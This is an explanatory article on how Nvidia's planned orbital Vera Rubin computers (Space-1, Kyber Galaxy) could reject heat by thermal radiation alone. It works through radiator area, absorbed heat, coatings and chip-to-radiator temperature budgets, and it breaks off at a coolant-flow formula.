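# Cooling Nvidia's Vera Rubin computers in orbit by radiation alone

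## What did Nvidia announce, and which problems did it leave open?

An orbital data center is one or more satellites carrying the kind of computers that fill large buildings on the ground. Solar panels supply the electricity, and radio or laser links bring data in and send results back. In 2026 Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips that run AI models, announced two computers for such satellites: the Space-1 Vera Rubin Module in March and Kyber Galaxy in December. Both use its Vera Rubin generation of processors, and neither has flown yet. Heat is one of the main obstacles, because a satellite has no surrounding air or water to carry it away.

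Nvidia wants to put a version of its Vera Rubin NVL72 computer into low Earth orbit, the region up to about 2,000 kilometers above the ground, where a satellite circles the planet in roughly an hour and a half to two hours. The NVL72 combines 72 Rubin graphics processing units (GPUs) and 36 Vera central processing units (CPUs) in a single data center rack, a metal cabinet roughly the height of a person with shared power, cooling and network connections. A GPU is a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units that work in parallel. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images, but they also suit the many multiplications in an AI model. The CPUs do the more varied work of running programs and keeping the GPUs supplied with data.

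Nearly all the electricity that a computer draws ends up as heat. When a transistor switches, charge flows through material that resists it, and the energy of the current passes to the atoms of the chip. Memory stores results as electric charges, which hold very little energy, and that energy also turns to heat when the next calculation overwrites them. A small share of the energy leaves the satellite in another form, mainly as the laser or radio beam that carries the results. SpaceX's *Starmind* gives an average draw of 120 kilowatts for the computer on the company's planned AI1 satellite. The satellite would therefore have to shed close to 120 kilowatts of heat while the computer runs, about as much as 80 household space heaters give off at full power.

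### The Space-1 module

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder and chief executive, introduced the Space-1 Vera Rubin Module on March 16, 2026, at the company's GTC developer conference in San Jose. In a press release that day, Nvidia (2026) described a computer with a tightly integrated CPU and GPU that can run large language models on a satellite, where size, weight and power are limited. The only performance figure in the release was that the module's Rubin GPU would deliver up to 25 times as much AI compute for inference (running a trained model) as an H100, an Nvidia data-center GPU from 2022.

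Nvidia did not explain how it got the factor of 25. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the Rubin GPU runs at 50 petaflops (50 quadrillion operations a second) on the ground, and dividing that by the H100's roughly 2 petaflops gives about 25. The Rubin speed is for NVFP4, a format that uses about four bits per number, and the H100 speed is for eight-bit numbers, so some of the gain would come from coarser arithmetic. If Nvidia did calculate the figure this way, it expects the GPU to reach the same peak speed in orbit as on the ground, and presumably to give off about as much heat.

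Nvidia published no power rating for the module in March, so nobody could calculate its heat output. SiliconANGLE noted that Nvidia also did not disclose the number of processors. On the ground, Nvidia mounts two Rubin GPUs with one Vera CPU, but it is unclear whether Space-1 does the same. The six new chips counted in Mobility Engineering's *NVIDIA’s Space 1 Vera Rubin Brings Data Center Computing to Orbit* (2026) are the types of chip in the whole Rubin platform, including network switches, so that figure does not give the number of processors in the module. It also does not appear in Nvidia's release.

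Nvidia made its smaller space computers available immediately but promised Space-1 only "at a later date". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Vera Rubin Space Module* (2026) blurred this difference by reporting its understanding that six space companies had already deployed the platform. Nvidia said that the six were using its accelerated computing platforms, which include much smaller machines. Of the five company heads quoted in Nvidia's release, only Baiju Bhatt of Aetherflux mentioned Space-1. The heads of Kepler Communications and Sophia Space mentioned the Jetson Orin, a compact low-power computer that fits on an ordinary satellite. The computers that the partners already had in orbit in March are therefore not evidence that anyone can cool a Vera Rubin there.

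Huang spent 43 seconds of the keynote on space. He called data centers there very complicated to build. According to Nvidia's *Transcript* (2026), he then said of heat, "there's no connection, there's no convection, there's just radiation." He said the company still had to "figure out how to" cool these systems and had many great engineers working on it. "Connection" makes no sense here and is almost certainly an error for "conduction", the third form of heat transfer alongside convection and radiation. The transcript has other misheard words, such as "Reuben" for "Rubin".

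Huang also used "radiation" in two senses within those 43 seconds. When he said that Thor, another of Nvidia's small computers, was "radiation approved", he meant particle radiation, the fast charged particles in space that disturb or damage electronics. Shortly afterwards, in the sentence about cooling, he meant thermal radiation, heat that leaves a surface as infrared light, which is the only way the computer can lose heat to the outside.

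### Conduction, convection and thermal radiation

Heat moves by conduction, convection and radiation. In conduction, atoms at the hot end of a material vibrate harder and jostle their neighbors, passing the heat along. This is how the handle of a metal spoon grows hot when the bowl sits in tea. In convection, a liquid or gas picks up heat and carries it along as it flows, as when a fan cools a hot chip by blowing air across it. Thermal radiation needs no material. Every object gives off electromagnetic waves because of its temperature, mostly infrared at everyday temperatures, and these waves cross empty space as sunlight does. People feel them as warmth on the face in front of a fire. The amount a surface radiates rises steeply with its temperature.

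A data center on the ground removes heat almost entirely by conduction and convection. Heat conducts from the chip into a metal plate, and water or another coolant flowing through the plate carries it away. The heat then passes to the outside air, sometimes with the help of evaporating water. The atmosphere is a free and practically unlimited heat sink. A satellite cannot release its heat this way because there is almost no matter around it to carry the heat away.

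Conduction and convection stop only at the outer surface of the spacecraft, though Huang's sentence could be read as saying that they stop in space altogether. Inside, metal conducts heat as well as it does on Earth, and a pump can push coolant through a pipe. GeekRadar's *NVIDIA’s Kyber Galaxy fits 72 GPUs into a smaller box* (2026) correctly explains that a liquid loop takes heat from the processors much as it would in a machine on the ground, and that the difference is where the heat goes next. In orbit it goes to a radiator, a panel on the spacecraft that gives off waste heat as infrared light. Weightlessness does remove one kind of convection inside the craft. Warm fluid no longer rises while cool fluid sinks to replace it, as happens on Earth, so a pump or fan has to move the fluid.

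As a computer in a vacuum gets warmer, it radiates more heat, until it gives off as much as it produces and its temperature levels off. This happens on any satellite. The difficulty is keeping that temperature low enough for the chips to survive, which for a given amount of heat requires enough surface to radiate from. If the surface is too small, the computer has to slow down or switch off, however much electricity it has.

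### From Space-1 to Kyber Galaxy

Nvidia's next announcement, on August 24, 2026, involved a larger computer to cool. In a press release mainly about CPUs for data centers on the ground, Nvidia (2026) said that SpaceXAI, the company formed from the rocket maker SpaceX and the AI developer xAI, planned to fly an adapted Vera Rubin NVL72. This computer, with as many processors as a full rack, would fly on the first satellite of Starmind, SpaceX's planned constellation for AI computing. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said the first launch would be in the fourth quarter of 2027 and a larger deployment would follow in 2028, according to Channel Insider's *SpaceXAI and Nvidia Take AI Into Orbit* (2026).

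Nvidia also wrote in the August release that power, thermal management (keeping every part within the range of temperatures it tolerates), bandwidth, reliability and physical integration impose "dramatically different constraints" in orbit from those in an ordinary data center. It added that it was working with SpaceXAI to adapt the rack to them. This wording is milder than Huang's in March, because engineers may already know how to meet a constraint. The release does not specify how far the two companies had come with each of the five.

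On December 1, at a GTC conference in Washington, Nvidia (2026) announced Kyber Galaxy, an orbital computer system it designed with SpaceX. The two companies intend to turn it into a reference architecture that other space companies can build from. TechSpot's *Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy is a space-ready Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) describes the cooling system as liquid loops and radiators that unfold in space. Nvidia told the press that it reworked the rack's thermal, mechanical and electrical parts for launch on a commercial rocket, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Develops Orbital Kyber Galaxy System for SpaceX’s 2027 Launch* (2026). The system has the same 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs as the ground version, although EconoTimes gives 32 CPUs.

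The peak speed stayed the same too. In a technical blog post of the same day, Nvidia (2026) gave a peak of 3.6 exaflops per satellite in NVFP4, or 50 petaflops for each of the 72 GPUs, exactly the figure for the Rubin GPU on the ground. Nvidia has not promised slower chips to make the cooling easier. However, a peak figure does not show how long the satellite can hold that speed, and GeekRadar found no figure for an operating satellite's sustained performance in Nvidia's public design notes. The published peak would still be correct if the computer reached it for only a few minutes before having to throttle.

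In March, Huang presented cooling in space as a task for his engineers. In its December release, Nvidia presented it as one of the attractions of orbit, saying that data centers there can use "abundant solar power and radiative cooling" and add capacity beyond the power and cooling requirements of infrastructure on Earth. The two accounts are compatible. Deep space is a very cold background that costs nothing to use, and a radiator consumes no water and needs no cooling towers. But somebody has to build the panels, launch them, unfold them and keep coolant running through them for years, and the December release doesn't show that Nvidia has finished that work.

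An earlier version of Nvidia's product page, *Space Computing*, listed four products, including the Space-1 module, which was meant for orbital data centers. The December version gives that role to Kyber Galaxy and does not mention Space-1. Nvidia does not appear to have said whether Kyber Galaxy replaces the module, whether it is the same project under a new name, or whether Space-1 will still be released separately. This matters to the companies listed on the older page as partners in orbital data centers, including Axiom Space, Starcloud and Sophia Space. As TechSpot reported, Nvidia has so far named no customer for Kyber Galaxy other than SpaceX.

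Kyber Galaxy comes in two classes, NVL72 and NVL4. The number in such names is normally how many GPUs are joined by NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection, so the NVL4 should have four. A machine of that size sounds more like a "module" than a rack does, and it may well have taken over the role of Space-1, but nobody outside the company can check this without a processor count for Space-1. Four GPUs give off about an eighteenth as much heat as 72, so a correspondingly smaller radiator can cool them.

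### Who has to solve the cooling

In March Huang said "we" when he spoke of cooling these systems, but by December Nvidia had left cooling to its partners. Nvidia states on its current product page that it provides the computers, while partners provide "the spacecraft, solar arrays, cooling, communications, and launch operations." For the first launch the partner is SpaceX, which designs and flies the satellites. Other companies that want to fly the system will have to find their own radiators and solar arrays.

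The division between Nvidia's work and its partners' is less sharp in practice, because both the amount of heat the radiator must handle and the temperature at which it can work depend on Nvidia's chip design. A chip that tolerates warmer coolant allows a hotter radiator, which gives off more heat per square meter. A partner can add or improve radiator panels, but it cannot make a Rubin GPU draw less power at full speed. This is presumably one reason Nvidia and SpaceX designed the system jointly.

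Nvidia aims to make Kyber Galaxy a third as heavy and a third as large as the rack on the ground. Ian Buck, the Nvidia vice president in charge of this business, told a briefing that it would have a mass of about half a metric ton, according to TechSpot, which could not tell whether the figure includes the radiators, the solar arrays and the rest of the satellite. GeekRadar takes the one-third targets to describe the compute package alone. That reading fits the division of work, since Nvidia probably wouldn't count hardware that it leaves to others. If so, the half ton includes little or none of the equipment that removes heat from the satellite.

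Nvidia also leaves the power supply to its partners. GeekRadar points out that a satellite with enough power for a heavy job may still have to throttle because it cannot reject the heat for long enough.

### Nvidia's own doubts and those of others

Press coverage of the announcements often mixes Nvidia's statements with objections from elsewhere. Nvidia itself named few open problems. Huang's remark in March is the only one of these statements that plainly described cooling as something the company had yet to work out. In the August release, Nvidia named constraints and said that work on them was under way. Its legal small print says the products will be offered "on a when-and-if-available basis", but this is a standard formula that Nvidia also uses for computers on the ground, so it isn't evidence of any problem specific to orbit.

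Journalists and the critics they cite have raised many more problems. Engadget's August article, *SpaceX to use NVIDIA GPUs for its Starmind project*, says technical hurdles, cost and trouble with scaling threaten to delay the constellation past its 2027 launch date. TechSpot cited unnamed experts who warned that data centers in space are still years away, and it listed unclear economics, particle radiation, debris, heat and latency (the delay before an answer arrives) as the reasons. GeekRadar raised a question about interruptions. Nvidia describes how Kyber Galaxy recovers when a particle upsets its electronics, but customers will also want to know how often the computer has to stop.

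Most of these objections concern whether an orbital data center is worth its price or will arrive on time, which could be problems even if the cooling works. TechSpot raises the one objection that bears directly on cooling. Nvidia has not disclosed how much power Kyber Galaxy draws, so outsiders can hardly judge how large its radiators need to be. The nearest public substitute is SpaceX's figures for AI1, 120 kilowatts on average and 150 at peak. Those figures describe how much power the satellite can supply to its computer, which may be more or less than 72 Rubin GPUs would use at full speed.

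## How much heat can a surface radiate away in orbit?

Outsiders can calculate the radiator area needed per kilowatt of heat without knowing Kyber Galaxy's power draw, because the same physical law applies to any warm surface. The area depends mostly on the radiator's temperature, but also on how much heat it absorbs from the Sun, the Earth and the rest of the satellite.

### The Stefan-Boltzmann law

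The law gives the heat flux from one face of a panel, in watts per square meter:

flux per face = ε × σ × T⁴

T is the temperature of the surface in kelvin (K). A kelvin is the same size as a degree Celsius, but the scale starts at absolute zero, so 20°C is about 293 K. σ (sigma) is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power, which is the same for every material. ε (epsilon) is the surface's emissivity, which measures how well it radiates heat on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect emitter.

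Emissivity depends heavily on the finish of the surface. For aluminum, it ranges from 0.02 to 0.8, according to Liles and Amundsen (2024) in *NASA Passive Thermal Control Engineering Guidebook*. Radiators have coatings with higher emissivity. Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, assumes 0.8 to 0.95 for them, and the calculations below use 0.9.

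For a panel at 45°C, T is about 318 K, and its fourth power is about 1.02 × 10¹⁰. Multiplying by σ gives 581 watts per square meter for a perfect emitter, and the emissivity of 0.9 reduces this to 523.

| Panel temperature | In kelvin | Heat flux per face at emissivity 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 20°C | 293 K | 377 W/m² |
| 45°C | 318 K | 523 W/m² |
| 70°C | 343 K | 708 W/m² |
| 97°C | 370 K | 956 W/m² |

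*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) reports that Musk wrote in January 2026 that GPUs are designed to operate at 370 K, which matches the last row. A radiator runs cooler than the chips it serves, so 370 K is closer to an upper limit for the radiator than to a working temperature.

Radiated heat rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so a small change in temperature has a large effect. Warming a radiator from 20°C to 70°C raises its absolute temperature by only 17%, but it radiates 88% more heat per square metre, so it can be little more than half the size. Emissivity has a much smaller effect. Across Turyshev's range of 0.8 to 0.95, the best coating radiates 19% more heat than the worst, while going from 300 to 400 K, the same study's range of radiator temperatures, increases the heat by a factor of 3.2. Good coatings are already close to the physical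 limit of 1, so a designer who wants a much smaller radiator has to run it hotter.

The temperature in the formula is that of the panel's surface, which is warmest where the heat enters and cooler toward the edges. Peabody (2022), in *Thermal Design for Spaceflight*, a course for engineers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, accounts for this with an efficiency, which is the heat the panel radiates divided by what it would radiate if all of it were as hot as its hottest part. Peabody recommends 80 to 90%. At 85%, a panel with a hottest point of 45°C radiates about 444 watts per square meter from each face, as much as if the whole panel were at 32°C. The figures in the table are for a panel that is the same temperature throughout.

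### One face or two

A flat panel can radiate from both faces if both have a clear view of space. One square meter of panel at 45°C then gives off 1,046 watts instead of 523. A panel fixed to the body of a satellite, or to the back of a solar array, can radiate from only one face.

To shed 1 kilowatt of heat, a panel that radiates from both faces and absorbs nothing needs 1.33 square meters at 20°C, 0.96 at 45°C and 0.71 at 70°C. If only one face radiates, each area doubles. For comparison, an H100 GPU can draw 700 watts, according to *Technical Report on AsterMind V1* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

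Published radiator areas are hard to compare because some authors count panel area and others count the total radiating surface, which is twice as large for a panel that radiates from both faces. Guo and colleagues specify panel area. They cite an estimate that about 4 square meters of panel can reject 4 kilowatts at 45°C, with an emissivity of 0.86 and both faces toward deep space. The formula gives almost exactly 4 kilowatts for those inputs, but would give half that if the 4 square meters were the total radiating surface.

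*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* uses the other convention, counting the area of both sides together. Its formula gives 38 square meters for 40 kilowatts at 370 K, "or 19m² double sided". Both numbers describe the same radiator. The paper then compares its result with images of SpaceX's Starlink V2 mini satellite, whose radiators look two to three times smaller, but it does not specify which of the two areas it used. Using the wrong one could account for most of the difference. The calculation also leaves out emissivity and absorbed heat, and both omissions lead it to underestimate the radiator area needed.

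For large satellites, this ambiguity makes a big difference to the size of the panels. Turyshev's base case, a satellite with a 1-megawatt computer, has an "effective radiator area" of 2,500 square meters. If that figure counts both faces of each panel, the panels cover 1,250 square meters.

Dividing the heat a radiator rejects by its area does not always show whether a published figure counts one face or two. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) describes a radiator of about 2 by 3 meters that rejects about 2 kilowatts and keeps the electronics at about 80°C. If the panel were also at 80°C, one face would emit 4.8 kilowatts and two faces 9.5, both far more than the design needs. So the panel must run much cooler than the electronics, absorb a good deal of heat, or have a generous margin. Any of these could account for a factor of two, so these figures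 don't show whether one face or both are radiating.

### Heat that the radiator absorbs

A radiator in orbit also absorbs heat, which it must radiate away along with the heat from the computer. NASA's *Earth Orbit Environmental Heating* lists three sources outside the satellite: direct sunlight, sunlight reflected by the Earth, and the Earth's thermal radiation. The satellite itself is a fourth source, because any warm part facing the radiator emits infrared toward it.

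The heat a face absorbs equals the strength of the incoming radiation times the area that intercepts it times the absorptivity, the fraction that the surface takes in. A surface has one absorptivity for sunlight, direct or reflected, and another for infrared from the Earth (*Novel Numerical Methods for Accurate Space Thermal Analysis*, 2025). The table below uses Peabody's ranges for the strength of each source. The last column is calculated for a satellite 500 kilometers up with a new, good coating that absorbs 10% of sunlight and 90% of infrared.

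| Source | Strength near Earth | Absorbed by a face turned straight toward it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sunlight | 1,316 to 1,420 W/m² | 132 to 142 W/m² |
| Sunlight reflected by Earth | 25 to 35% of direct sunlight | about 30 to 40 W/m² at noon |
| Earth's infrared | 208 to 265 W/m² | about 160 to 205 W/m² |
| Other parts of the satellite | depends on the design | depends on the design |

A well-coated face absorbs more heat from the Earth than from the Sun, even though sunlight is more than five times as strong as the Earth's infrared.

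Subtracting the absorbed heat from the emitted heat gives the net balance. For each square meter of a two-faced panel:

heat rejected = 2 × ε × σ × T⁴ − heat absorbed by both faces

Peabody sizes a radiator for an electronics box that produces 40 watts. The radiator has one radiating face, at 35°C with an emissivity of 0.85, and stands edge-on to the Earth. Allowing for the shallow angle, the Earth takes up about a fifth of the face's view, and the face absorbs about 41 watts per square meter. It emits 434 watts per square meter, which leaves 393 to remove the box's heat, so about a tenth of a square meter is enough.

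The same geometry gives a reasonable figure for a larger radiator. If both faces of a panel stand edge-on to the Earth and have an emissivity of 0.9, they absorb about 85 watts of the Earth's infrared per square meter of panel. A little reflected sunlight and some heat from the satellite bring this to about 100, which changes the 1-kilowatt example as follows:

| Panel temperature | Panel area for 1 kW, nothing absorbed | Panel area for 1 kW, 100 W/m² of panel area absorbed | Increase |
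|---|---|---|---|
| 20°C | 1.33 m² | 1.53 m² | 15% |
| 45°C | 0.96 m² | 1.06 m² | 11% |
| 70°C | 0.71 m² | 0.76 m² | 8% |

The hotter panel loses a smaller share of its cooling capacity because the absorbed heat stays the same while the emitted heat grows. This gives designers a second reason to run a radiator hot. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) calculates that a radiator at 350 K (77°C) emits about 650 watts per square meter and absorbs 150, for a net 500. Rejecting 1.25 megawatts of heat would therefore take 2,500 square meters of radiator, with a mass of about 12.5 metric tons. According to the paper, raising the temperature to 400 K increases the emitted heat by a factor of 1.71. The net heat would increase by a factor of 1.92, and the area would fall to about 1,300 square meters, provided the chips could tolerate the higher temperature.

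The area a radiator needs rises faster as the absorbed share grows. In Turyshev's calculation, a radiator that absorbs 20% as much heat as it emits needs 25% more area than one that absorbs none, and one that absorbs 40% as much needs 67% more. A radiator that absorbs as much as it emits could not cool anything at any size.

### Turning the panel away from the Sun and the Earth

The simplest way to reduce absorbed heat is to point the panel so that little radiation falls on it. A panel exactly edge-on to the Sun intercepts almost no direct sunlight. If it is 10 degrees off, one face intercepts 17% of full sunlight and, with the coating assumed above, absorbs about 24 watts per square meter.

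Many designs for orbital data centers use a dawn-dusk orbit, which follows the line between day and night and keeps the satellite in sunlight nearly all the time. The Sun is roughly at a right angle to the plane of the orbit, and the Earth lies within that plane, so a panel can be edge-on to both if its faces point forward and backward along the satellite's path. Little sunlight reflected from the Earth reaches the panel, because much of the ground below is dark or in low sun.

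The orbit's angle to the Sun changes with the seasons by up to about 30 degrees because the Earth's axis is tilted. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) instead treats the orbit as perpendicular to the Sun's direction all year. The satellite can compensate for the change by turning slowly as it circles, but this gives its control system another task to perform reliably.

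No orientation takes the Earth completely out of a radiator's view. At an altitude of 500 kilometers, the planet fills nearly a third of the full sphere of view around the satellite, and a panel turned edge-on to it still has part of it in view on both sides. A higher orbit helps a little. Liles and Amundsen's guidebook also describes how the heating changes on other orbits, which pass through the Earth's shadow on each circuit. In the shadow, the satellite receives the Earth's infrared but no direct or reflected sunlight. A computer that runs without a break still needs a radiator sized for the hottest part of the orbit.

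The solar arrays are harder to avoid. They have to face the Sun squarely, so a radiator that is edge-on to the Sun stands at a right angle to them. Placing it behind the arrays keeps it in their shadow but exposes it to heat from their warm backs. According to Peabody, each wall of a cube takes up a fifth of the view from any other wall, and the same fraction applies to a square radiator that meets a square array of equal size at a right angle. If the back of the array is at 60°C and also has an emissivity of 0.9, the radiator face next to it absorbs about 113 watts per square meter, more than twice what it absorbs from the Earth when edge-on. Designers can leave a gap between the two or give the back of the array a finish that emits little infrared, though that finish would make the array run hotter.

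The arrays also block part of the radiator's view of space. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) lists blockage by arrays, antennas and other equipment among the limits on heat rejection, along with the radiator's area and orientation. Turyshev accounts for such losses by multiplying the emitted heat by a view factor of 0.7 to 0.9. With a factor of 0.85, the radiator has to be about 18% larger, before accounting for any heat it absorbs.

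*Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference* avoids the conflict by using the back of the solar array, which faces away from the Sun, as a one-faced radiator. The design target is to reject 370 watts per square meter at 20 to 30°C, close to the 377 in the table for 20°C. Cooling 1 kilowatt this way takes about 2.7 square meters, which the satellite already needs for its solar cells. In the paper's calculations, which make near-ideal assumptions, the back stays below 24°C even at an altitude of 600 kilometers.

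### Coatings and how they age

A radiator coating should reflect sunlight but emit infrared well. One surface can do both because nearly all sunlight has wavelengths shorter than 3 micrometers (thousandths of a millimeter), while a panel near room temperature radiates almost entirely at longer ones. White paint reflects most sunlight and emits at the longer wavelengths almost as well as a perfectly black surface.

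Mirrors with a transparent front layer work better still. Sunlight passes through a thin sheet of quartz or Teflon, bounces off silver or aluminum behind it and leaves again. The sheet emits infrared well, so it radiates the panel's heat. Such mirrors and white paints emit almost as well as a blackbody, according to *Thermal Surface Finishes*, a chapter by Gilmore, Stuckey and Fong in a standard handbook. NASA's survey of small-satellite technology lists solar absorptivities of 0.07 to 0.09 for new silvered Teflon tapes and 0.08 for a quartz-type reflector. The three white paints in Liles and Amundsen's guidebook absorb more, from 0.23 to 0.34.

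These differences matter a great deal on a panel in the Sun. Peabody calculates that a white-painted spacecraft side with an area of 1.125 square meters, a solar absorptivity of 0.21 and a temperature of about 18°C emits 410 watts. When it faces the Sun, it also absorbs 329 watts, which leaves only 81 watts for cooling the equipment, compared with 410 watts in the shade.

A coating cannot keep out the Earth's infrared in the same way. At any given wavelength, a surface that emits well also absorbs well, and one that absorbs poorly also emits poorly. The Earth radiates at much the same wavelengths as the panel, so a coating that rejected the Earth's heat would also stop the panel from radiating the computer's heat. Only the panel's orientation and position can reduce this part of the load.

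Coatings darken in orbit. NASA attributes this to single oxygen atoms in low Earth orbit, ultraviolet light in higher orbits, and cosmic rays, and notes that some coatings end up absorbing substantially more sunlight. Their emissivity changes much less, and Peabody writes that engineers often leave it unchanged in their calculations. If a coating's solar absorptivity rose from 0.08 to 0.30, a radiator face in full sunlight would absorb 410 watts per square meter instead of 109. At 20°C that is more than the face emits, so it would heat the computer instead of cooling it. The same aging would hardly affect a panel that stays edge-on to the Sun.

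Engineers allow for aging by sizing the radiator for the worst conditions they expect at the end of the mission. According to Peabody, engineers at Goddard assume a darkened coating, the strongest sunlight and the highest power all at once, keep a 5°C margin, and often add 30% to the estimated heat early in the design. On a small science satellite, this adds little radiator area. A 30% allowance on a radiator of 2,500 square meters would add 750 square meters, so builders of orbital data centers have a strong incentive to measure their heat loads early and reduce the allowance.

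### Does the cold of space cool things quickly?

The panel emits the same amount of heat whatever it faces. Deep space has a background temperature of around 4 K by Peabody's figure, so almost no heat comes back from it. This cold does not draw heat out of an object, although many people expect it to cool a computer quickly.

Even a much warmer background would have little effect on a radiator. At 4 K, the background delivers less than a thousandth of a watt per square meter. At 100 K, or −173°C, a panel with an emissivity of 0.9 would absorb about 5 watts per square meter from it, which is 1.4% of what the panel emits at 20°C. Peabody goes further, saying that surroundings below about 200 K have very little impact on the size of a radiator near room temperature. This understates their effect a little, since by the formula, surroundings at 200 K would make a 20°C radiator 28% larger and a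 70°C radiator 13% larger.

Sunlight can also make surfaces in space near the Earth hot. Peabody gives a temperature range from about 393 K (120°C) in full sunlight to about 3 K in shadow. A surface that produces no heat would approach these temperatures if left there long enough, and a satellite can have one side near each extreme.

A satellite has no surrounding air to carry heat away by conduction and convection, so it has to radiate its heat. On the ground, an ordinary fan removes roughly 50 watts per square meter for every degree Celsius between a surface and the air, so 20°C air takes about 2,500 watts from each square meter of a surface at 70°C. Thermal radiation removes 708 watts from the same area. Engineers on the ground can also fit a large surface into a small space by adding rows of thin fins, as on the heat sink of a desktop computer. This gains little in a vacuum, because fins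 that face each other absorb most of each other's radiation. A radiator in orbit therefore has to be spread out flat, which takes up a lot of room.

*Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* describes a 25-kilogram computer cartridge that produces 5 kilowatts of heat and loses its cooling. The cartridge warms by 0.4°C a second, so a safety margin of 25°C lasts about a minute. If it switched off at 70°C and had a square meter of bare surface facing deep space, thermal radiation would cool it by only about 3.4°C in the first minute. The paper concludes that the hardware must cut its own power, because commands from the ground could arrive too late.

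## How does the heat get from the chips to the radiator?

A Rubin GPU gives off up to 1,800 watts of heat from silicon smaller than a playing card. Radiating that much heat takes about 2 square meters of panel, so the heat has to travel several meters and spread over an area about a thousand times larger. Heat flows only from warmer places to cooler ones, so the temperature drops at every step and the radiator is always cooler than the chip.

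### Seven steps and what they cost

The heat starts at the junctions inside the transistors, where the current switches. It flows through the silicon into the chip's package, which usually has a metal lid that spreads it sideways. A soft filler carries it across the joint between the lid and the cold plate, a metal block with fine channels for coolant. The filler has to be better in orbit than on the ground, where air in any remaining microscopic gaps conducts a little heat, because in a vacuum those gaps conduct almost none.

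In the cold plate, heat passes from the channel walls into the coolant. A pump pushes the warm coolant through pipes to the radiator, where it flows through tubes attached to the panel. The heat passes through the tube walls, spreads through the panel and radiates from its surface as infrared light. The cooled liquid then returns to the chips.

Turyshev adds up these costs as follows:

junction temperature = radiator temperature + drop in package + drop in cold plate + drop along the loop + drop inside the radiator

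Each temperature drop caused by conduction equals the heat flow multiplied by a thermal resistance, in degrees per watt. Rubin's coolant averages 50°C on its way through the computer, and *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* estimates a junction temperature of 85 to 90°C. A drop of about 37°C between junction and coolant at 1,800 watts gives a resistance of about 0.02°C per watt. Half the power would produce half the drop, so a chip that runs slower can use warmer coolant.

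The rest of the budget below assumes that the coolant is 3°C hotter than the tube wall, and that the panel radiates 85% as much heat as it would if all of it were as hot as the tubes.

| Place | Temperature | Cost of getting there |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor junctions | 87°C | |
| Coolant, on average | 50°C | 37°C |
| Radiator tube wall | 47°C | 3°C |
| Radiator face, effective temperature | 34°C | 13°C |

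With an emissivity of 0.9, each face of the radiator gives off 456 watts per square meter. If the radiator were as hot as the chip junctions, each face would give off 859. The 53-degree drop between the junctions and the radiator therefore nearly doubles the radiator area needed.

### Coolant at 45°C

On the ground, the coolant in a Vera Rubin rack is 75% water and 25% propylene glycol, a common antifreeze. It can enter at up to 45°C and leaves at roughly 55°C, according to Nvidia's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*. Summer air is cooler than that in most places, so an operator can cool the liquid in dry coolers, which are large outdoor coils with fans. Nvidia promotes the 45°C inlet temperature as a way to avoid chillers, the refrigeration machines many data centers use. Ali Heydari, Nvidia's director of data center cooling, said some climates might still need them for perhaps 1% of the year.

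In orbit, warmer coolant allows a smaller radiator. If the computer needed its coolant at 25°C instead of 45°C, every temperature in the loop would fall by 20 degrees. Each radiator face would then give off 352 watts per square meter instead of 456, and the panels would have to be 30% larger. The liquid returning from the radiator must stay below 45°C even in the hottest part of the orbit and after the radiator's coating has aged.

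Rubin racks also suit orbit because liquid cools every chip and network component, so the system needs no fans, which would be useless in a vacuum. Earlier liquid-cooled servers had cold plates only on their GPUs and CPUs, and fans blew air over everything else. Somebody adapting one of those servers for space would have to fit cold plates to dozens of small parts or put the whole machine in a pressurized box. Nvidia has already done most of the redesign for liquid cooling to serve data centers on the ground.

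### Chips at 370 K

In a post on X on January 20, 2026, Musk gave a GPU temperature of 370 K (97°C), which is reasonable for a chip. It is between Rubin's estimated junction temperature and 105°C, the temperature at which Nvidia requires the GPU to slow down, according to *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference*.

If the radiator's tube walls were at 97°C, the coolant would average about 100°C and the chip junctions would reach 137°C, far above their 105°C limit. Even a radiator at 350 K (77°C), which some studies assume, would be too hot, because it is only 28 degrees below the limit and the temperature drop across Rubin's package and cold plate alone is 37 degrees. Turyshev also warns that fast processors generally need to stay well below the temperature that would destroy them if they are to remain efficient and last.

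*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, published in July 2026, nevertheless uses 370 K (97°C) as the radiator's temperature when it estimates that a 40-kilowatt satellite needs 38 square meters of radiating surface. The paper states that it leaves out emissivity, absorbed heat and heat transport. With chips at 370 K and the temperature drops from the table above, the tube walls would be at 57°C. Each face of the panel would give off about 514 watts per square meter and absorb perhaps 50, so the satellite would need 86 square meters of radiating surface (43 square meters of panel), 2.3 times the paper's estimate.

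The paper assumes passive cooling, in which heat reaches the radiator without a pump through a "highly conductive path", and describes this as plausible even for 100 kilowatts. Solid metal is impractical for such a path except over short distances. A copper bar carrying 1,800 watts from one GPU over 1 meter with a temperature drop of 20°C would need a cross-section of 0.225 square meters and would have a mass of 2 metric tons. Passive cooling on this scale would require either heat pipes (sealed tubes in which a fluid evaporates and condenses) or spreading the chips out so that each sits next to its own piece of radiator.

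The smaller radiators on SpaceX's Starlink V2 mini satellite don't show that the estimate is right, because the satellite probably produces less heat than the paper assumes. The paper's figure of 40 kilowatts is based on the size of the solar arrays and an efficiency of 30%. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference* estimates an efficiency of 18% for the later Starlink V3. At that efficiency, the V2 mini's arrays would supply only 24 kilowatts.

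### Moving 120 kilowatts with a pump

The flow a liquid loop needs depends on the heat, the liquid's specific heat capacity (the energy that warms 1 kilogram by 1°C) and how much the liquid may warm up:

flow = heat ÷ (specific heat capacity × temperature rise)

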